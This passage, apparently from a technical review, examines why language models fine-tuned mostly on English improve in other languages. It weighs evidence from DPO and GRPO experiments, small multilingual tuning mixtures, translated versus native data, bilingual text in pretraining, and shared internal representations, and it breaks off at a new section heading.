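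They then trained an assistant with DPO. They translated 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate four answers to each in the target language, and used a reward model to choose the best and worst answers. Using the English reward model raised the assistant's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English reward model did at least as well as the target-language reward model in all four cases.

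Zhang and colleagues had to infer that preferences learned from English comparisons also apply to answers in other languages. These experiments provide direct evidence for this, using reward models that can process text in those languages, which T5-base mostly could not.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

The newer experiments mostly concern mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program can check the final answer, so no reward model is needed. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

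*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* applied GRPO with 1,000 English problems to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on four benchmarks, averaged over eleven languages including English, rose from 12.00% to 22.45% for the base model and from 12.25% to 19.37% for the version specialised in mathematics. The instruction-tuned version rose only from 22.45% to 23.51%.

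The same English data raised the base model's score by about ten points and the instruction-tuned model's by one, presumably because the instruction-tuned model had already learned much of what GRPO taught the base model. Some of the base model's gain also has little to do with mathematics. The reward favored a clear format and staying in the requested language, and the share of off-target replies fell from 11.41% to 3.12%.

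The team also measured how efficiently gains transfer. They divided the relative gain in a language the model was not trained on by the relative gain in the training language, then averaged this ratio over the benchmarks. The base model scored 1.95 after English training, meaning that accuracy in the other languages grew almost twice as much as in English in relative terms. A low starting accuracy can inflate this index. If the other language rises from 5% to 10% while the training language rises from 50% to 60%, the index is 5, although the training language gained twice as many points. The researchers warn against reading the index without the accuracies.

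Their most useful experiment for this dispute compares training on more English with training on more languages, using the same number of examples. The table shows the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, averaged over eleven languages.

| Training examples | English only | With translations of the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.24% | |
| 2,000 | 55.82% | 57.87% (English and Russian) |
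| 3,000 | 57.13% | 58.38% (English, Russian and French) |

Adding more English problems kept raising the average score, so an English-only stage can achieve more than the smallest experiments suggest. But the same number of examples raised the average more when some were in Russian or French, even though these were translations of problems the model already had in English. This advantage shrank from about 2 points to 1.25 as the training sets grew, and only larger experiments could show whether it eventually disappears.

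*GRPO Beyond English* covers nine models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, including both base models and assistants. A program generated the training puzzles from templates in each language, and the team left out tasks with a lot of English content, so the language of the training prompts is better controlled than in the other experiments. The table shows the models' average accuracy gain, in percentage points, on the kinds of puzzle they had trained on.

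| Test language | Gain from English training | Gain from training in the test language | English gain as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 87% |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 85% |
| Spanish | 22.7 | 27.5 | 83% |
| Japanese | 21.5 | 26.8 | 80% |
| Thai | 22.6 | 28.6 | 79% |
| Russian | 21.1 | 26.9 | 78% |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 75% |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 74% |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 61% |
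| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 54% |

For most languages, English training produced at least three quarters of the gain from training in the language itself, but Telugu and Swahili gained much more from their own data. The differences were smaller on types of puzzle that were not in the training data. French improved by 8.8 points with English training and 8.7 with French training, while Swahili improved by 5.9 with English training and 7.4 with Swahili training.

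English was often not the best language to transfer from. Training in Spanish raised French scores by 24.6 points, more than English did, and training in Bengali raised Telugu scores by 23.1. Scores in Korean, which none of the models were trained on, rose 23.5 points with English training but 26.3 with either Russian or Japanese. The transfer evidently doesn't depend on anything special about English. The paper reports that an earlier study with two base models also found strong transfer from English, Chinese and German.

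These gains are narrower than an improvement in Telugu or French might suggest. In every run in the table, the model earned extra reward for reasoning in English, whatever the prompt's language. After English training, it reasoned in English about 90% of the time on prompts in other languages. It only had to understand a short puzzle in Telugu, solve it in English and give an answer that a program could check. The Telugu runs also included practice in English reasoning, so the table compares prompt languages, not purely Telugu training with purely English training.

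Several models became much worse at difficult mathematics after training on the easier puzzles. In the three Qwen3 models that were already assistants, accuracy in languages other than the training language fell by 14 to 21 points on average. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this drop, which was one clear advantage of English, while training on all eleven languages together prevented it less reliably. The team ran each combination only once, so the results for single models and languages are uncertain, but the drop appeared in too many of them to be an accident of one run.

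## Evidence that small amounts of non-English data matter

Ryan and colleagues credit Tülu 2's gains in other languages to the 13.1% of its fine-tuning data that is not in English, but they compared finished models, which differ in much more than the language of their training data. Two controlled experiments provide better evidence that small amounts of non-English data help. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, replaced 40 English examples with translated ones, and Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, replaced 200 English conversations with Spanish ones. Both teams got better answers in several languages, including some absent from the tuning data.

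### Which assistants improved

Ryan and colleagues tested nine models with about 7 billion parameters. Two were base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Four were finished assistants built on them, and the other three were earlier versions of those assistants, after supervised fine-tuning but before preference tuning. (Meta never released that version of Llama 2 Chat.)

The test languages were Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. In TyDiQA, the model has to copy the answer from a short passage. Each TyDiQA prompt began with one worked example, and a classifier trained to recognise equivalent answers compared the model's answer with the correct one. Belebele, the multiple-choice test, has 900 questions in each language.

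The table shows how the four assistants did on TyDiQA compared with their base models.

| Assistant | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Preference tuning | Change on TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | Llama 2 | Many sources, 13.1% not in English | DPO on UltraFeedback | Better in six of nine languages |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Unpublished, probably mostly English | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Worse in most languages |
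| Starling | Mistral | Many sources, several of them shared with Tülu 2 | Reinforcement learning from GPT-4's feedback | Better in most languages |
| Zephyr | Mistral | UltraChat, 0.1% not in English | DPO on UltraFeedback | Significantly worse in six of nine languages |

In each pair of assistants with the same base model, the one with more linguistically mixed data did better, so differences in pretraining can't explain the pattern. Most of the change seems to happen during supervised fine-tuning. Ryan and colleagues attribute most of it to that stage, and Zephyr's earlier version had already become worse in most languages before its developers applied DPO.

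The preference data is unlikely to explain the contrast between Tülu 2 and Zephyr, because both were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Whatever non-English text UltraFeedback contains did not make up for Zephyr's losses, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that almost nothing in that text was useful.

### Other differences between the datasets

The mixed datasets differ from UltraChat in content as well as language. Tülu 2's data includes FLAN's academic exercises, and Starling's includes Open-Orca, which is based on them. Both models were therefore trained on examples similar to test questions, while Zephyr was fine-tuned only on chat data.

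This matters for TyDiQA because the correct answer is a short excerpt, and a model that has learned to chat may surround the right words with an explanation. Kew and colleagues saw this on a similar test, where their chat models tended to give long replies instead of the single word or name that counted as correct.

Ryan and colleagues ran into the same problem elsewhere in their study, when they asked models to guess a secret word from a conversation and capped replies at ten tokens. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored badly because it began by explaining its guess and ran out of tokens. When they raised the limit to 100 tokens and used the model's own chat format, its results were much closer to those of the other assistants. In TyDiQA, the worked example and the request for a direct excerpt should have kept answers short, but they may not have been enough for Zephyr.

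Belebele avoids the problem because the model only has to give the right letter the highest probability. No model became significantly worse in any language, so Zephyr apparently understood passages about as well as before, even in the languages where it had become worse at extracting answers. A change in how Zephyr answers explains this better than a loss of ability in those languages. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a fall of three or four points could go undetected with 900 questions, and a model already near chance has little room to fall.

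Most Belebele results improved significantly. UltraChat contains so little non-English text that any improvement in Zephyr's scores outside English would be hard to credit to that text. Tülu 2 improved on Belebele in all nine languages, with the largest gain in English. Ryan and colleagues take this as a sign that multilingual data does not harm English, but we would also expect this result if the model learned the task mainly from English examples and applied it in other languages. They also note that when fine-tuning helps in English, it often helps in other languages.

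Ryan and colleagues also tested two assistants from Chinese companies. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat improved on Belebele in nearly every language except Telugu. Yi-6B-Chat did not improve significantly in any language on either test, and it became worse at extracting answers in a few. Yi's fine-tuning data includes a dataset that is almost entirely Chinese, and they guess that Qwen's data was more multilingual. This would fit their explanation, but Alibaba has not released Qwen's data. Yi also did not improve significantly in English, so something other than a lack of linguistic variety may have kept it from improving.

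The paper states that the multilingual data "explains" Tülu 2's improvement, but the researchers' summary on the Stanford AI Lab website calls it "a possible explanation". A comparison of released models better supports the more cautious wording. (The summary also gives the non-English share as 14.1%, which is probably a slip, since the paper's table puts English at 86.9%, which leaves 13.1%.)

### Whether gains follow the amount of text

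Tülu 2's gains are hard to explain by the stray text teaching each language directly, because the languages with the most text should then have gained most. Korean, Russian and Indonesian are the only test languages among the nine most common in the data after English. Even if Tülu 2 improved on TyDiQA in English and all three of these, two of its six gains must have come in languages with fewer than 3,761 messages each, or less than 0.3% of the data. Bengali got worse, so those two must be among Arabic, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu.

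About two thirds of the non-English messages are in Spanish, French, Japanese, German, Portuguese and Italian, and Ryan and colleagues tested none of them. If the stray text explained an improvement in Finnish or Swahili, most of that improvement would probably have to come from text in other languages, such as Spanish and French. That would also be cross-lingual transfer, but from languages other than English.

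Bengali is the paper's main example of too little data hurting performance. All four assistants became worse at extracting answers in Bengali, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu 2 and 0.8% for Starling. Ryan and colleagues note that Tülu 2's data had only 71 Bengali messages and UltraChat had none. But Tülu 2 improved on Belebele in Bengali after training on the same 71 messages, so the shortage cannot be the whole explanation, and something about the extraction task must have mattered too.

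### Forty translated examples

Shaham and colleagues tuned PaLM 2-S, a base model that Google pretrained on hundreds of languages. Their tuning set had 1,000 English examples from LIMA and 3,640 from Open Assistant, which they translated into 11 other languages with Google Translate. Each mixture they tested contained every example exactly once, in one of the 12 languages. This is a clean substitution because it changes an example's language but not its content.

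To score a mixture in Hebrew, for instance, they tuned one model on the mixture and another on the whole set in Hebrew. Both models answered 617 requests, and a larger PaLM 2 model compared the answers. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders. An answer won if the judge chose it both times, and the pair counted as a tie if the choice changed with the order. If $w$ is the share of wins and $t$ the share of ties, the score is

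$$w + \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

A score of 50% therefore means the mixture did as well in Hebrew as a tuning set entirely in Hebrew. The judge agreed with human raters about 75% to 80% of the time in the four languages the team checked.

Tuning on any one language greatly improved instruction-following in the others compared with the untuned base model. The model tuned on English had the highest average score and the one tuned on Hindi had the lowest, but even the Hindi model scored above 30% in nine of the other 11 languages. So the same study provides good evidence for transfer from English, and the question is how much a few examples in other languages can add to it.

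When Shaham and colleagues replaced just 1% of the English examples in an instruction-tuning set with examples in 11 other languages, the average score in those languages rose substantially. That 1% was about 40 examples, or three or four per language.

In a second experiment, they took the non-English examples only from Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. With the 1% mixture, each of these five languages would have had about eight examples. Scores also improved in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, none of which appeared in the tuning set. In at least one model, therefore, a little text in some languages helps in others, which is the effect Ryan and colleagues would need for Tülu 2.

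Shaham and colleagues then divided the whole set evenly among more and more languages and tested the models on the six they had left out. The average score rose as they added a second, third and fourth language, reached almost 50%, and then levelled off. So a model tuned on four languages could do nearly as well in a fifth as a model tuned only on that language.

The study found no clear pattern in which languages help each other. Among seven Slavic languages, neither a shared script nor mutual intelligibility predicted how well instruction tuning transferred. This makes it more plausible that Spanish text could help in a distant language such as Finnish.

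It is less clear what the 40 examples taught the model. They added no new content, because each one replaced its own English version. They also didn't teach it to reply in the user's language. The researchers read the answers and found that their models consistently did this already, whichever language they had been tuned on. The examples must therefore have improved the answers themselves. A plausible guess is that after English tuning the model gave fuller and better organised answers in English than in Hebrew, and a few examples were enough to teach it to use the same style in other languages.

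The effect probably doesn't depend on a fixed number of examples, so the figure of 40 can't be applied directly to the disputed datasets. UltraChat contains at least 1,385 messages in other languages, far more than Shaham and colleagues used, and Zephyr still became worse on TyDiQA. But those messages make up only about 0.1% of UltraChat, while the 40 examples made up 1% of a much smaller set. Some of the UltraChat messages may also be English text that the software mislabelled, or Spanish sentences in an otherwise English conversation.

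### Two hundred Spanish conversations

Kew and colleagues used base models trained on much less text in other languages. Their main experiments started from Llama 2 7B, which is also Tülu 2's base model, so their results are more directly relevant to Ryan and colleagues' explanation.

The first model was tuned on 3,200 English conversations from Open Assistant. For each later model, another 200 of the English conversations were replaced with ones in a new language, adding Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French in turn. The last model's data therefore had 1,000 non-English conversations, or 31.25% of the set. To keep out stray text in other languages, the data included only conversations whose language was identified by software with at least 80% confidence. This makes the English-only baseline more trustworthy than most of those in the previous section.

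The effect depended heavily on what they asked the models to do.

| Test | What the model had to do | Effect of adding languages to the tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answer a request in the language of the request | Large gain from Spanish alone, little more after Russian |
| Sentence simplification | Rewrite a sentence in simpler words in the same language | Similar to chat when the instructions were in the same language |
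| Extractive question answering | Copy the answer from a passage | Marginal gains in languages such as German and Chinese |
| Commonsense questions | Choose one of five letters | No consistent gain |
| Inference | Decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it | No gain |

Chat improved about as much in languages missing from the tuning data as in languages included in it. But the gains appeared only in languages that were reasonably common in Llama 2's pretraining data. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, the answers stayed poor no matter how many languages the tuning set contained.

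Much of the improvement in chat probably came from replying in the right language. GPT-3.5 graded each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6, and Kew and colleagues gave every answer in the wrong language a 1. If a model replies in the right language a share $a$ of the time, and those replies have an average grade of $q$, its reported average is

$$aq + (1-a)$$

Suppose that replies in the right language average 4 both before and after the change, while their share rises from 50% to 100%. The reported average then rises from 2.5 to 4, even though the answers in German are no better than before. The sentence simplification scores can rise in the same way, because the researchers multiplied them by the share of replies in the right language.

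They interpret their results similarly. They think the model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and a few multilingual examples teach it the simple rule of replying in the language of the request. This cannot explain the PaLM 2 results, because PaLM 2 already followed that rule, so small amounts of multilingual data probably have at least two separate effects.

Kew and colleagues go further and call two to three tuning languages "both necessary and sufficient" for this kind of generalisation. Their case that two or three are sufficient is good, since they found the same pattern with Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and, in a narrower range of languages, Falcon 7B. Their case that more than one is necessary is weaker. Llama 2 13B usually replied in the right language after Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned it on Dolly's English examples alone. Falcon did well in French after English-only tuning.

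Training length might explain part of the difference. Kew and colleagues trained each model for 2,000 steps with 64 sequences per step, which is 128,000 sequences from only 3,200 conversations. If each conversation filled one sequence, the model would have gone through the data 40 times. Repeating the same English answers that many times may give a model a bias toward English that a shorter run would avoid.

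### What this means for Tülu 2

In one of Kew and colleagues' mixtures, which added Spanish and Russian, 12.5% of the conversations were not in English. That is close to Tülu 2's share, 13.1% of messages, and the base model was the same. The mixture clearly helped with chat. In the two formats that Ryan and colleagues tested, it helped only marginally with extracting answers and did not consistently help with multiple-choice questions.

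The best evidence that a little non-English data matters concerns chat, which Ryan and colleagues did not test, so it does little to explain the gains they measured. A better explanation seems to be that the models learned FLAN's tasks mostly from English data and transferred what they learned to other languages.

Still, the comparison does not rule out that the stray text contributed. Tülu 2's fine-tuning set is about 100 times larger than Kew and colleagues', so the same percentage of non-English text amounts to far more of it, including thousands of messages from FLAN. Exercises in Korean or Indonesian could teach a model the format of a test in ways that 400 ordinary conversations cannot. The tests also differ, since commonsense questions require knowledge that a reading comprehension test supplies in its passage.

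Kew and colleagues also came close to testing what happens when the non-English text is deleted from a real dataset. They tuned Llama 2 7B on the 9,846 top-rated Open Assistant conversations, which cover more than 30 languages, and compared it with a model tuned on only the English subset. The model tuned on the full set almost always replied in the language of the request in German, Bulgarian and even Icelandic, without getting worse at English. The English-only model did so less reliably. However, the full set was three times as large as the English subset, and its volunteers wrote in other languages on purpose.

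The variety of languages in a dataset may matter more than the amount of text in each. When Kew and colleagues divided a fixed total of 400 non-English conversations among more languages, helpfulness increased with each added language. When they kept the languages fixed and added conversations, helpfulness increased less. By this measure, Tülu 2's mixture is useful because even its rarest languages add variety. A developer who removes all but the most common languages could therefore lose more than they would expect from the number of messages deleted.

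### Native text against translations

All the non-English examples in Shaham and colleagues' experiments were machine translations, and 40 of them were enough to help, so text doesn't have to be native to be useful. Kew and colleagues directly tested whether translated text is less useful than native text.

The researchers' original mixtures used conversations that volunteers had written in Spanish, Russian and other languages. For a second version, they used GPT-3.5 to translate English conversations from the original set into the same languages. Chat performance did not differ significantly between the two. This also rules out another explanation for their main result, that the non-English conversations helped by adding new kinds of request, because the translations added none.

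However, their test may have been too easy for models tuned on translated data. GPT-3.5 had translated the test requests as well as the training data, so these models were tested on the same style of language they were tuned on. The researchers inspected some of the requests and judged them decent, but found metaphors translated word for word. In Hindi, for example, "bullet points" was translated literally, in a way a native speaker would probably not use. German and French requests mostly used formal and masculine forms. A model tuned on native conversations might handle slang or informal questions better, but a test like this would hardly show it. Shaham and colleagues' test requests were also machine translations.

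The judge's grades may also not reflect clumsy language. Kew and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's grades for the original answers with its grades for English translations of them, and for most languages the two distributions were very similar. Translation tends to smooth over awkward wording, so the grades probably depended on what the answers said rather than how natural they sounded.

The human ratings in Chirkova and Nikoulina's study were less favourable to translated data, which improved the choice of language but not the answers. This weak evidence suggests that translated examples may be better at teaching a model which language to use than how to answer well.

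### What a badly translated example can teach

Neither Shaham and colleagues nor Kew and colleagues used deliberately bad translations. Google Translate and GPT-3.5 produce much better text than Pythia would have produced when attempting a Telugu translation for UltraFeedback, so the two studies' results are only indirect evidence about the worst text in the disputed datasets.

Of the things a model can learn from badly translated examples, it is most likely to learn which language to reply in. A clumsy Korean answer to a Korean question still shows that the reply should be in Korean. For this purpose, it matters more that the request and answer are in the same language than that they are well written. They were in the same language in all the examples that Shaham and colleagues and Kew and colleagues added. In a FLAN exercise that asks in English for a Spanish translation, they are not,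 however good the Spanish is. Most of Tülu 2's stray non-English text comes from ShareGPT, where people who wrote in Korean would usually have received Korean answers, so much of it is probably useful for teaching a model which language to reply in.

Preference pairs can also teach a model to reply in the prompt's language, but only if the two answers are in different languages. If UltraFeedback ranks a Korean answer to a Korean question above an English one, DPO pushes the model towards replying in Korean. If both answers are in bad Korean, the pair contains no information about reply language. If the English answer is ranked higher because GPT-4 rated it more helpful, DPO pushes the model towards replying in English instead.

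The layout of an answer should also survive poor translation fairly well. A numbered list is still a numbered list, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question is still short. The 40 translated examples that improved PaLM 2 may have worked by teaching the model how to lay out answers, since it already replied in the right language.

There is much less reason to expect badly translated text to teach facts or good style, and a mistranslated fact or a false rhyme could only do harm. In both controlled experiments, and with the translated mathematics problems in the previous section, translations worked without adding new content, so the results can't show that a model learns content from them.

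A model can also learn to reply in a language without learning to make sense in it. Kew and colleagues found that after multilingual tuning, most of Llama 2's Icelandic answers were nonsense, although they looked convincing at first glance and passed automatic language identification. A developer who checked only the language of the replies would have counted them as successes.

Developers can get these benefits without bad translations. Two hundred Spanish conversations produced most of the improvement in Llama 2's chat, and GPT-3.5's translations worked about as well as volunteers' writing. A developer who removes badly translated text from a dataset could therefore replace it with a few hundred well-translated conversations in several languages. Removing it without a replacement might make the model reply in English more often, and tests like Belebele would not reveal this because they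 only require the model to answer with a letter.

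## What the base model already learned in pretraining

The third explanation is that the gains come from abilities the base model learned in pretraining. If so, English examples and stray Korean ones could both trigger a gain without being its source.

If this is right, a better prompt should bring out some of the ability without any training. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found this when they asked PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter base model, to translate from English into 44 languages. With the usual prompt, which names each language in English ("French:"), PaLM wrote in the requested language only 69% of the time. Naming each language in the language itself ("Français:") raised this to 97%, and raised average translation quality from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. With five worked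 examples in the prompt, the chrF score rose to about 50.

PaLM's parameters were the same throughout, so the prompt caused much of the apparent lack of ability. Kew and colleagues' 200 Spanish conversations may have helped Llama 2 in a similar way, since they mostly seem to have taught it which language to reply in. But translation is a narrow task, and PaLM's success at it doesn't show that a base model already knows how to give helpful answers in all 44 languages.

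### Non-English text in "English" corpora

Models that developers describe as English-only have usually also been trained on text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran language identification software on every line of five corpora and on a sample of C4, the web text used to train T5. English Wikipedia contained about 983,000 non-English tokens, and the news corpus CC-News contained about 201 million, or 1.5% of its text. They estimate that C4 contains 406 million non-English tokens, although its makers had filtered it to keep only English.

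RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, was trained on all of these corpora except C4. Its data had about 222 million non-English tokens, which is only 0.78% of the total but includes 40.3 million in Spanish and 37.8 million in German. It also had about 219,000 tokens in Korean and 48,500 in Swahili. These are rough estimates. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read a sample of the lines labelled non-English in a corpus of stories and found that about a quarter were English, many of them snippets of dialogue.

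They then tested how well the models could label parts of speech in about 50 languages. For the larger version of RoBERTa, accuracy correlated at 0.67 with the amount of text in each language in its training data, and more weakly, at −0.30, with grammatical distance from English. For T5, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13, but it rose to 0.31 when they controlled for languages outside the Latin alphabet, many of which T5's tokenizer cannot represent.

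This fits the pretraining explanation but doesn't prove it. Spanish and German are common in English corpora, but they also share an alphabet and many words with English, which could help a model that had read very little of either. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say the obvious next step is to retrain the models on purely English text. They doubt that anyone could produce enough of it, because automatic filters make mistakes and there is too much text to check by hand.

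### Removing bilingual text from pretraining

Experimenters can still remove most of the non-English text and see what changes. Briakou and colleagues first searched PaLM's data for text that contained both English and one of the 44 other languages. They divided the data into pieces and found such text in 1.4% of them, while 0.34% of all pieces had at least one sentence together with its translation. In total, they found over 30 million translation pairs that nobody had included on purpose, with at least thousands for every language.

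They then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, removing more of this text each time and replacing it so that the amount of training stayed the same. The table shows how well the models translated from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without worked examples. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely the words and short phrases in a translation match those in a reference translation.

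| Pretraining data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Without any non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training data, but removing them cut the small model's score by more than half. The larger model's score fell much less. Even after the researchers removed all the non-English text they could detect, the larger model could translate into English, but only from languages that use the Latin alphabet. The researchers suggest that it used text their software had missed and similarities between the languages.

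A model's ability to write in another language depends heavily on whether its pretraining data included that language. With five worked examples, the larger model scored 26.5 chrF when translating from English into a group of languages that includes Korean, Russian and Arabic. A version pretrained without non-English text scored 4.9.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of abilities. The researchers trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish, then repeated the training without the roughly 2% of documents that contained both languages. The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Most of the removed documents mixed the two languages but contained no translations. Restoring only the 14% of removed documents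 that contained translations brought the score back to 20.2.

Part of the loss came from writing in the wrong language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained on the full data wrote German 86.6% of the time. The model trained without bilingual documents did so only 43.6% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. But removing those documents hardly changed the model's ability to understand German. It chose the most plausible continuation of a German text 35.0% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the model trained on the full data and 25% for guessing. Some other tests were too hard to reveal a loss. On German science questions, for example, both models scored no better than guessing.

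This suggests that a model can learn to understand German from German text alone, and that translations mainly teach it to switch between languages on request. However, *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for training data with 100 times as much English as Chinese. Replacing every document that mixed the two languages with a single-language one raised perplexity on Chinese text from 40.5 in the control to 66.0, and lowered average accuracy on two Chinese benchmarks from 37.9% to 32.8%.

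A model that sees little Chinese may depend more on English words in Chinese documents to connect the two languages. Llama 2, with about 2% non-English text in pretraining, is closer to this case than to Shao and colleagues' balanced mixtures. But about half of the Chinese documents contained some English, often company names or technical terms. Removing these documents probably also removed much of the Chinese writing about technology and science, and the control did not account for this.

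### How a change learned in English could reach German

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which revises a list of numbers for every token, called the token's internal state. In the usual account of cross-lingual transfer, the early layers encode what the words mean, so sentences with the same meaning have similar states in every language by the middle layers, and the later layers turn this meaning into words of a particular language.

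Shao and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For 3,000 sentences with translations, they checked how often a sentence's hidden state was closest to that of its own translation. In the model trained on all the data, the rate was 1.7% at the lowest layer measured, 60.6% at layer 6, 93.7% at layer 12 and 81.2% at layer 23, the last. In the model trained without bilingual documents, the rate at layer 12 was still 92.5%. The same measure for single words fell from 68.7% to 55.1%, which may explain why removing those documents hurt translation but not understanding.

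A simplified calculation shows why similar states would lead to transfer. Suppose one part of a middle layer multiplies a state $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$. A training step on an English example with state $h_{\mathrm{en}}$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, h_{\mathrm{en}}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient, which describes how the model's error depends on the output $Wh$. For a German prompt with state $h_{\mathrm{de}}$, the output then changes by

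$$\Delta W\, h_{\mathrm{de}} = -\eta\,(h_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot h_{\mathrm{de}})\, g$$

The German output moves in the same direction as the English one, but how far it moves depends on how similar the two prompts' states are. If the states have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the German output moves 90% as far, and if they are at right angles, it doesn't move at all.

Suppose a model's middle layers represent the English and German versions of "Name two rivers in France" similarly. Training the model to answer the English request then also makes it more likely to answer the German one, and the later layers can still produce the answer in German. Real training changes many layers at once over thousands of steps, so this example shows only how transfer could work.

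Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, looked for meaning shared across languages in a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had tuned on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, the datasets also used for Zephyr. They generated ten answers per language to each of 100 questions. In the middle layers, answers to the same question had similar states whatever their language, but this grouping was much weaker in the last layer. They also describe an earlier study by Wendler and colleagues (2024), who identified the words that Llama 2's states corresponded to at each layer. The states were closest to English until the late layers, even when the model was about to write in another language.

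Both results are observations. They show that meaning and language can be told apart in the model's states, but not that the model relies on this when it answers. Tran and colleagues therefore used the middle layer to train the model. For each prompt in Spanish, Russian, German or French, they compared the middle-layer state of an answer, $y_l$, with those of $N$ answers to the English version of the prompt:

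$$r(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(y_l,\, y^{\mathrm{en}}_{l,i}\big)$$

They then used DPO to favour higher-scoring answers. A second version of the score also used the final layer, and was lower for answers whose states there looked more English than, say, Spanish. The table shows the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo after two rounds of training.

| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
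|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Trained on middle-layer similarity | 26.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Trained on similarity with the language check | 22.8% | 18.6% | 14.7% | 17.9% | 18.6% |

Without the language check, an English answer to a Spanish question could score very well, which probably explains the collapse outside English. With the check, the model improved in every language. This supports the idea that the middle layers carry the content of an answer and the final layer carries its language. But the training prompts were in all five languages, so the experiment doesn't test whether English examples alone would have had the same effect.

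In the most direct intervention so far, Li, Yong and Bach made mGPT less toxic across 17 languages by turning down 36 neurons. A single change inside a model can therefore affect many languages, at least for toxicity.

### Limits of the shared representations

Similar states need not be identical, and the languages a model learns seem to influence each other. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that were nearly identical except for their training data. Some learned only English, and others also learned one of eight other languages. The researchers used 3,000 common English words to line up the models' states, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as where "wedding dress" lay between red and white.

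A second language shifted the positions of the English concepts more than a change of random seed usually did in English-only models. This was true in all 32 comparisons, which included controls for the amount of English, the total amount of training and overlap between the documents. The shifts were largest on average in the middle layers, where meanings are supposed to be shared. So the languages interact there, but the meanings still depend on what the model has read. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure how much this affects a model's answers, and their models were trained on at most about 100 million tokens.

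Facts seem to be shared much less than general meaning. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted each fact into the pretraining data up to about 1,000 times in each of two languages, then asked multiple-choice questions about it. To compare the value of the two languages, they fitted the equation

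$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B + \varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_A$ is the accuracy on questions in language A, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much reading a fact in language B helps the model answer in language A, compared with reading it in A itself. A ratio of 100% would mean that the language made no difference.

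For English and Arabic, the average over both directions was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters. For English and Russian, it was 1.9%, and it reached only 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. Learning a fact in one language therefore barely helped the models answer questions about it in the other.

The researchers traced much of this poor transfer to a lack of shared tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that every word fragment had a different token in each copy. The model transferred no facts between the copies. When they initialized the two tokens for each fragment with half of their representation in common, the ratio rose to 82.7%. French and Spanish share many tokens with English, so facts may transfer better between those languages than these results for Arabic and Russian suggest.

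Making a model's internal states more similar across languages may not be enough for it to share facts between them. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining small models on text that switches between languages made their states for a text and its translation more similar, and that this lasted through later training on one language at a time. But when Gaber and colleagues mixed languages within documents, fact sharing rose only to 2.2%, and training the model directly to align its states gave 2.5%.

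These results don't count heavily against the pretraining explanation. A model that learns from English examples to answer directly can also do so in German, using facts it already knows in German. If it knows a fact only in English, learning to answer directly won't help it much with that fact in German. This would fit the ratings in Chirkova and Nikoulina's study, where a model tuned on English made more factual mistakes in other languages.

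### What the pretraining mixture changes

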